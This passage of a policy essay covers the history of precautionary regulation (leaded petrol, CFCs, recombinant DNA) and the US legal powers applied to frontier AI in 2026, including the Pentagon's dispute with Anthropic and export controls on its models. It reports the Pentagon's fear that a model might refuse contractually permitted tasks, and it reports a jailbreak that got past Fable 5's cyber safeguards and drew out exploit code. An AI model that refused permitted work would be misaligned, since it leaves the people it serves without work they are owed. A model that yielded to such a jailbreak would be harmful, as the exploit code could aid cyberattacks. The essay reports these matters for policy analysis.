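Average lead in American petrol fell from about 2.2 grams per gallon before 1970 to 1.0 in 1981 and less than 0.1 in 1987, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*. EPA's *Biomonitoring* (2023) gives a median blood lead level of 0.6 micrograms per decilitre for children aged one to five in 2017–2020, 96% lower than in 1976–1980. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of children of that age with more than 10 micrograms per decilitre fell by 98% between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002.

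The 1973 rule deserves only part of the credit. New cars that needed lead-free petrol were replacing old ones, manufacturers were removing lead from paint and food cans, and later rules cut lead in petrol much further. But there is good evidence that petrol mattered a great deal. The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* found that blood lead fell in every country it examined when lead was removed from petrol. Opponents of the rule also overestimated its cost to industry. They had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson know of only one closure that anybody blamed on the rule, that of a small, old refinery.

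Removing the lead also helped scientists discover how harmful it had been. In the early 1970s, doctors worried about children with more than 40 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Nearly all American children then had more than 10, so researchers had hardly any children with low exposure to compare them with. As levels fell, researchers could test for smaller effects, and they found that even low exposure was associated with lower intelligence and behavioural problems. Scientists could not have produced the proof the companies had asked for while cars were still burning so much lead.

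### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to another oxygen atom and can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so losing it would lead to more skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any loss, and some companies wanted years of further research before acting.

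American shoppers and manufacturers acted on CFCs before the federal government did, although people often describe the response as the work of scientists and diplomats alone. On 17 June 1975, the household products company SC Johnson announced that it had removed CFC propellants from its production lines. Before any federal ban took effect, the amount of CFCs released from American aerosols fell by about 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

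The figures don't show how much of the drop came from consumers worried about ozone. Other propellants were often cheaper, and some companies may have been preparing for a ban. But the move away from CFCs made a ban easier, because shoppers had already seen that they could have deodorant and hair spray without them.

In March 1978, three agencies, including the EPA and the FDA, ordered an end to "non-essential" CFC propellants. The EPA relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most aerosols by 15 October, and to stop making the sprays two months later. The agencies exempted some medical inhalers and aircraft maintenance products. They acted before anyone had measured damage to the ozone layer, but they had statutory authority and support from the National Academy of Sciences, and the market had already shifted.

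The ban had dealt with the easiest part of the problem. The EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to control refrigerants and other uses, but years went by without such controls. By the mid-1980s, growth in these uses had made up for much of the earlier fall in world production.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third each spring. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs, while others suggested changes in air currents or in the sun's activity. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while scientists still disagreed about the cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators had set the Antarctic hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Two weeks after the signing, researchers announced that aircraft flying into the hole had found strong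 evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing it.

When governments signed the treaty, they had thirteen years of research on Molina and Rowland's theory, which predicted a slower, worldwide loss of ozone regardless of what was happening over Antarctica. American producers also had reason to accept the treaty, because it would bind their European competitors too.

According to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), the treaty's members at first agreed only to halve production and imports of certain CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998. But the treaty also provided for regular scientific reviews, after which members could tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. Every country has since joined, and ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level by about 2066, according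 to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment.

Collingridge wanted decisions that people could easily undo if they proved mistaken. The Montreal Protocol shows another use for flexibility. Negotiators can begin with a measure that reluctant governments will accept, then strengthen it as the evidence improves. This works only if the danger grows slowly enough. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so although the treaty came in time to prevent the worst damage, it could not prevent all of it.

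### Recombinant DNA

In genetic engineering, the scientists doing the work raised the alarm. By 1973 they could cut a gene out of one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium, according to The Scientist. They knew of no one who had been harmed, and few people outside biology had heard of the technique.

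Researchers largely observed the pause until February 1975, when scientists, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. A low-risk experiment would need little more than ordinary good practice, while a dangerous one would need a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The participants wanted scientists to postpone a few experiments altogether.

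The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. No statute allowed it to regulate genetic engineering as such, so it made the guidelines a condition of its grants. A university that broke them could lose its funding, but a company that took no federal money could legally ignore them. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none.

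On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised hearing on whether to ban the research, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for riskier experiments, and many residents objected that nobody had asked them. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that scientists might create something that would turn on its maker. The next month, the council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

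A board of residents, none of them genetic engineers, then spent months questioning scientists on both sides and recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. In early 1977 the council made the NIH guidelines local law for everyone in the city, including companies. It also added requirements such as safety training and seats for laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the work. The law filled the gap within Cambridge that the NIH could not fill and Congress had left open.

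The local rules did not drive the industry away. Cambridge Day says the debate led to the city's biotechnology boom. Clear rules may well have reassured companies, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted them anyway, so it is hard to know how much the ordinance contributed.

Scientists also tested their fears. In one experiment, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, oversaw the first revision of the guidelines between 1976 and 1978. The agency kept relaxing them as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

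The relaxation of the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA gives better evidence of whether the precautions were needed than the quiet New Year's Day in 2000 gives about Y2K repairs. If strict containment had been all that prevented disaster, accidents should have become more common as the NIH relaxed the rules and more laboratories took up the work. They didn't, so most of the early experiments were probably much safer than people had feared. The precautions were still a small burden compared with the harm that scientists thought possible in 1974, although some of them came to regret the delay. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, became one of its fiercest critics.

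The NIH could relax its guidelines without going to Congress. Relaxing them would have been harder if one of the 1977 bills had written the details into law. But the scientists who wrote the guidelines also wanted to get on with their experiments, so Cambridge residents had reason to ask whether these scientists should decide what risks other people would bear, even though they turned out to be right about most of the risks.

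### What remembered cases can show

People remember thalidomide because it did terrible harm. If it had been harmless, Kelsey would have kept a useful sleeping pill from Americans for a year or two, and few historians would know her name. Lead and CFCs are also remembered because their dangers were real. Famous examples are therefore a skewed sample for judging early action, since they became famous partly because of how they turned out.

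Suppose, as an invented example, that officials act early on 100 warnings, of which 20 prove real and 80 false. Historians later write about 16 of the 20 real dangers but only 8 of the 80 false alarms. A reader of these histories would conclude that officials were right two times in three, when they were right only one time in five.

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms. They concluded that only four were clearly needless regulation, one of them the swine flu programme of 1976. In many of the others, the danger was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or officials had never regulated.

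The study is a useful answer to people who assume that most precautions are mistakes. It doesn't give the rate of false alarms, because the authors started from examples that people had complained about. They may have missed needless rules that annoyed a small industry for a few years. The result also depends on how they classified cases where the science was unsettled, which are the cases people argue about most.

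Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is another of their four cases. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it after large doses caused bladder cancer in rats. Consumers protested, and Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that saccharin causes these tumours by a process that does not seem to occur in people. As with thalidomide, officials used existing powers before they had proof of harm to humans, but this time the public opposed them and the fear of harm appears to have been unfounded.

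The famous cases are better evidence of how a measure can work than of how often early action succeeds. A single example is enough to prove that countries can tighten a treaty's limits as evidence arrives, or that funders can control researchers through grant conditions without a new statute. To estimate how often officials are right, someone would have to list the warnings that scientists gave in a particular year, before anyone knew which were real, and follow all of them, including those that officials ignored. Without the ignored warnings, the estimate would include the harm from needless rules but leave out people who suffered because no rule came in time.

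## Older US laws used to reach AI

The FDA could hold back thalidomide because Congress had already given it power over new drugs. No federal statute gives anyone similar power over frontier models, so an official who wants to act on them has to find authority in a law Congress wrote for something else. The official looks for wording broad enough to cover AI, then checks what the president or agency must declare before using the law and which exceptions apply.

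*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, ranks the available powers by how useful they are likely to be. The Defense Production Act comes first, followed by export controls, emergency powers, conditions on federal money and consumer protection law. LawAI concluded that these laws could support parts of a licensing system for frontier models but not a complete one.

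One of the weaker candidates is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which would have to be read broadly to cover AI. It lets a president who proclaims a national emergency shut down devices that emit radio waves and could serve as long-distance navigational aids, which arguably describes most computers in a data centre. But LawAI reports that no president has ever used section 606(c), and doubts that courts would apply it to AI.

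Since LawAI wrote its ranking, Trump has revoked the main AI order based on the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department has used export law against a released model. The Pentagon has also tried to exclude an AI company under supply-chain laws, which the ranking does not include.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry towards military needs. Congress has since widened the Act's definition of "national defense" several times. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have come to use the Act as a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy.

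The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress extended it, according to Rozenshtein's February article *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Congress has presumably renewed it, since CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reports that the administration invoked it in October to boost petrol and diesel production.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president move a government contract ahead of a company's other orders. Officials used this power during the coronavirus pandemic to get masks and ventilators on time. It could also give the government priority access to an AI model that other customers already use.

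Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let a president use it.

LawAI describes how a president could try to turn the allocation power in Title I of the Defense Production Act into a licensing system. The government could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met its safety requirements, or order other developers to prioritize different work. LawAI thinks this is unlikely, because even during the pandemic officials used Title I to increase production, not to restrict it.

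Section 705, in Title VII of the Act, lets the president obtain the information he needs to administer the Act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department exercises this power for him and has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to collect information about frontier models. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training powerful general-purpose models or intended to. The companies had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and give the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous.

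Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). No publicly known model had used that many when Biden signed the order. Companies also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

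The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but it published no details at the time. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

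Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups objected that Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a production law, to regulate. The Act helps the government get things made, and a company training a chatbot for the public isn't filling a defence order. Ball and Frazier (2026) add in *Kicking the Tires* that Title VII is a mixture of provisions for administering the rest of the Act, which makes it an odd source of power over a whole industry.

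The reply to critics of Biden's order is that section 705 is meant for gathering information. The order did not require developers to get permission to train or release a model. LawAI found the public arguments against the order legally dubious but accepted that this use of section 705 was unusual. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one time, while AI companies would have had to keep reporting indefinitely. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using section 705 even for occasional surveys in peacetime would intrude on the lives of business owners.

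The reply seems right about reports, but it is weaker if the government demands the model itself for testing before release. Ball and Frazier think such a demand doesn't fit neatly under any part of the Act. Nobody had sued over the reporting duty when LawAI wrote, and after the revocation a court no longer had occasion to settle the question.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. By LawAI's count, the Act was the sole or main basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared since 1976 under the usual procedure.

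A president can base a new measure on an emergency declared years earlier. In 2015 President Obama declared one over cyberattacks from abroad, and Biden relied on it for another part of Executive Order 14110. Under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, American cloud companies would have to check the identity of foreign customers and report any transaction that might let a foreigner train an advanced model useful for cyberattacks. Biden separately used the emergency powers act to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

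Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials", such as books and films, from the Act. In 2020 Trump tried to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, under the Act, but two federal judges blocked his restrictions, partly because people used the app to share informational materials.

It is unclear whether the exemption also protects AI models. A chatbot's answers look like information because people read them. Model weights are harder to classify because they can be sent like any other data, but they control what a computer does and make no sense to a human reader.

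The Act also doesn't cover sales by American companies to American customers, but LawAI suggests the government could require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. The largest developers sell worldwide, so in practice most of their models would have to pass. Ball and Frazier expect courts would reject such a strained reading, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump imposed under the Act.

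### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't need an emergency to act. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury;
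- they cannot reasonably avoid that injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

If a developer advertised that it tested every model for dangerous capabilities but skipped the tests, the FTC could call the claim deceptive under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Releasing a model with poor safeguards might count as unfair even before it injured anyone, but the FTC would have to show that injury was likely.

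LawAI's model for applying section 5 to AI is the FTC's data security enforcement. The agency sued companies that had failed to protect customers' data, and most settled, agreeing to adopt better practices and allow outside audits. In several cases, companies also had to delete models built from illegally collected data. The FTC could seek similar settlements with AI developers, one company at a time.

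Using section 5 of the FTC Act to govern AI would be slow, and the section suits injuries to consumers better than dangers such as weapons development. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, but in December 2025, under new leadership, it set aside its order in the case.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency make companies answer questions for an industry study, even if it suspects none of them of wrongdoing. The answers can include confidential business information. In 2025 the agency used this power to ask seven companies about AI chatbots that act as companions.

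On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. The investigation could reveal some of the evidence that Casper and colleagues say companies keep to themselves. But to make a company change a model, the FTC would still need to bring a case under section 5 or reach a voluntary settlement.

### Contracts and supply-chain exclusions

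The government can also set terms as a customer. Presidents have broad power over federal contracts, as long as their policies have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. Federal contracts for refrigerators already require contractors to report on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. LawAI suggests a similar clause that would stop AI contractors from publishing an advanced model until someone had reviewed it and found it safe. A developer could avoid the clause by giving up government business.

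Two other laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier it considers risky. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it worried that the global technology trade left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

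The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). It gives suppliers a chance to respond, but officials can act first when there is an urgent national security need.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used both laws against Anthropic. The Pentagon had been using Claude on terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two because it thought Claude could not yet be used safely for either purpose.

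On 24 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

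Rozenshtein argues that the legality of an order under the Defense Production Act would have depended on what Hegseth demanded. If the Pentagon had wanted the same model under a contract without restrictions, it could have said that the product was unchanged and that the president may set conditions when he allocates services. Anthropic could have answered that its restrictions are part of what it sells, so Claude without them would be a new product. The Act does not clearly let the government order a product that a company doesn't make. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government here.

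An order to retrain Claude to remove safety behaviour it had learned in training would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Anthropic could also have argued that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, a free speech question that no court has settled.

Hegseth chose the designation. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Days later, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both laws. The company challenged each designation in a different court.

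### The litigation

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, and that the law did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company.

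The government's evidence was thin. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The day after the designation, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government's lawyers had also retreated from Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other customers.

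Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that had decided the leaded petrol case, upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In the majority's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under its contract.

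Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate laws, as the government had argued in a filing described in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But the courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

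The two courts also emphasised different facts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot see or alter Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The appeals court was more concerned about what Anthropic might build into the model. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to any company that trains an AI model. The government had also conceded to Judge Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its rivals'. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover nearly every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

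On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other federal agencies may use Claude.

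### Using the same powers to remove safeguards

Biden used the Defense Production Act to learn about safety tests, and Hegseth threatened to use it to remove limits on what a model may do. Contract terms can also strengthen or weaken safeguards. LawAI proposed them to make developers more careful, while Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Laws written for national defence are easy to use for either purpose, because officials can sincerely disagree about whether a particular safeguard helps or weakens national defence.

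Biden's order may even have helped Hegseth, since Rozenshtein points out that it weakened any argument by Anthropic that the Defense Production Act doesn't apply to AI at all. Anyone who wants to stretch an old law for safety should ask what an official with the opposite aim could do with the same reading. Section 705 does fairly well on this test because it would mostly give a hostile official information. The allocation power does badly because it might let that official dictate the terms on which a company provides its model.

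Hegseth reasonably argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic said publicly that it accepted this. The Pentagon was free to buy from another company, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recognised, so it did not need a supply-chain law to end the relationship. Rozenshtein thinks the dispute arose because Congress had never set rules for military AI, leaving an official and a company to argue over them under a Cold War production law.

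| Power | Trigger | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president considers it necessary for national defence | Priority for government orders, acceptance of contracts, allocation of goods and services | Largely untested beyond priority orders |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The government needs information to administer the Act | Reports and records | Gives no power to stop a model; a later president can end the reports |
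| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat at least substantially from abroad | Limits or bans on transactions involving foreigners | Exempts informational materials and misses purely domestic sales |
| FTC Act, section 5 | An unfair or deceptive practice | Changes in conduct, outside audits, sometimes deletion of a model | Works one company at a time and suits consumer harms best |
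| FTC Act, section 6(b) | An industry study, with no accusation needed | Answers, including confidential business information | Cannot by itself change how a company behaves |
| Federal contract terms | A government purchase | Safety measures, or the removal of restrictions, as a condition of sale | Companies can turn down the business |
| Supply-chain exclusion | A finding that a supplier puts government systems at risk | Removal of the supplier from the government work that the law covers | Judges disagree about whether openly stated restrictions count as a risk |

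## Export controls applied to a released AI model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, the second power in LawAI's ranking, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein calls this the first time the government enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. The controls lasted eighteen days, and no court ruled on whether they were lawful.

### Export control law before June 2026

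The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods and software. The regulations define "technology" as information, such as a blueprint or technical manual, needed to develop, make or use a controlled item.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, known as a "deemed export." If a chip company in California shows a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats that as an export to India. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents or to certain protected people such as refugees, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

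Most controls appear on a public list, but an "is informed" letter goes privately to a single company. According to Just Security, the department has fairly regularly sent these letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for dealings with particular Chinese customers that might be involved in making weapons of mass destruction. Wider public rules often followed. Because the chip letters covered physical products and named buyers, companies could easily work out which sales needed a licence.

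The government also briefly had an export rule written for AI models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added model weights to the control list. The rule exempted models with published weights because nobody can contain weights once they are public. In May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the control on weights as unenforced, not repealed, so it may still be law. Either way, officials had given up the one control designed for restricting models by the time they wanted to restrict one, thirteen months after the announcement.

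### From the letter to the removal of the controls

Anthropic let only selected partners use Mythos 5 because it is unusually good at exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the public. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks, and officials learned of it.

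On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to export either model to any country or give access to any foreign person, "wherever located". The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

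Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that evening but kept its older ones available. A company facing criminal penalties has good reason not to guess its customers' nationalities, though Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

The restrictions also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could keep the models from some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

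Security specialists who wanted the models for defensive work objected. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking the government to lift the controls and commit to a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and the two sides then talked daily.

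On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. He also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. He kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For the next four days, large institutions could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, while the public still had no access to Fable 5, which had more safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models.

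Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials were worried because they thought Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern was unrelated to Fable's safeguards. European officials and other American allies were frustrated to find that their access depended on decisions in Washington.

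The department removed the remaining controls on 30 June. Lutnick posted that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*), although no statute requires developers to get approval. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a program that screens users' requests and the model's responses. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls.

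### The dispute over the danger

Rozenshtein summarises the administration's account, given by David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. He thought it serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

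Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and worked only in particular circumstances, whereas a universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that the few software flaws revealed by the narrow jailbreak were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It complained that officials had given it only spoken evidence.

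Neither side has published enough for an outsider to judge. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 matters most, because withdrawing Fable would achieve little if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But Tom's Hardware reports that in one case Amazon's researchers also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is more serious than finding one. Anthropic's first statement did not mention the exploit code.

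The quick repair is also inconclusive. It supports the complaint that Anthropic could have acted when officials first asked, but a minor flaw would also have been quick to fix. Anthropic's broader argument is stronger. The company does not think any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and the new classifier targets only one technique. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, the department would soon have to recall most of the leading models.

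Some people suspected that the administration was using the controls to punish Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was then in court. They had some reason to, since Defence Secretary Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that he had been right to remove the company from the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But within two weeks the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

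### The power to act by letter

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the two provisions it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the department's likely reasoning. The order needed all of the following to be true:

1. The department could impose this licence requirement by letter.
2. The models fell under the Export Administration Regulations, and not under the exception for published software.
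3. A foreign person who used a model over the internet received an export.

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the regulations as the authority to act by letter. It lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk of a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names six of these countries, including China and Russia, and adds a group of embargoed countries. The definition of the end use is narrow, covering work such as developing, operating or repairing certain military items to support the intelligence branch of a country's armed forces.

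Lutnick did not identify any such use of Fable or Mythos, yet he restricted every foreign person. The best defence of this breadth is that section 744.22 also covers the risk of diversion, in which a product reaches a listed country through another country, as when someone in Beijing uses an account opened in Toronto. The department seems to have had this in mind, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June discussed "diversion risks". But people can divert almost any online service this way, so the argument would extend a rule about a limited group of countries to every country.

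The choice of section 744.22 also made the offer of a licence less useful than it looked. Anthropic could have applied, but officials review applications under that section with a presumption of denial, which means they normally refuse them.

The letter's other basis was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 act. It directs the commerce secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and expressly allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". This describes what Lutnick did much more closely.

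However, the power applies only to technology that the government has identified under the preceding subsection. Under the U.S. Code, identification involves several departments and a period for public comment. Officials must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The wording lets the secretary quickly impose an interim control on technology that officials have already identified. It doesn't clearly let the secretary skip identification, though a defender could argue that interim controls exist for emergencies, when there is no time for that process. Nothing public suggests that Fable or Mythos had gone through it.

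The same section contains another limit, which the Harvard Law Review essay overlooks. The essay considers whether the government could have used economic sanctions instead, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It argues that sanctions would have been an even weaker basis, partly because the emergency powers act exempts informational materials and, it says, the export regulations do not. But under section 4817(b)(4), the secretary may not use that section to control anything the emergency powers act exempts. If a court decided that a model or its answers are informational materials, the department would lose this part of its case too.

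### Whether Anthropic had published the models

The export regulations don't cover software that its developer has already made widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls on Fable, which it had offered to hundreds of millions of people. The exception would help much less with Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

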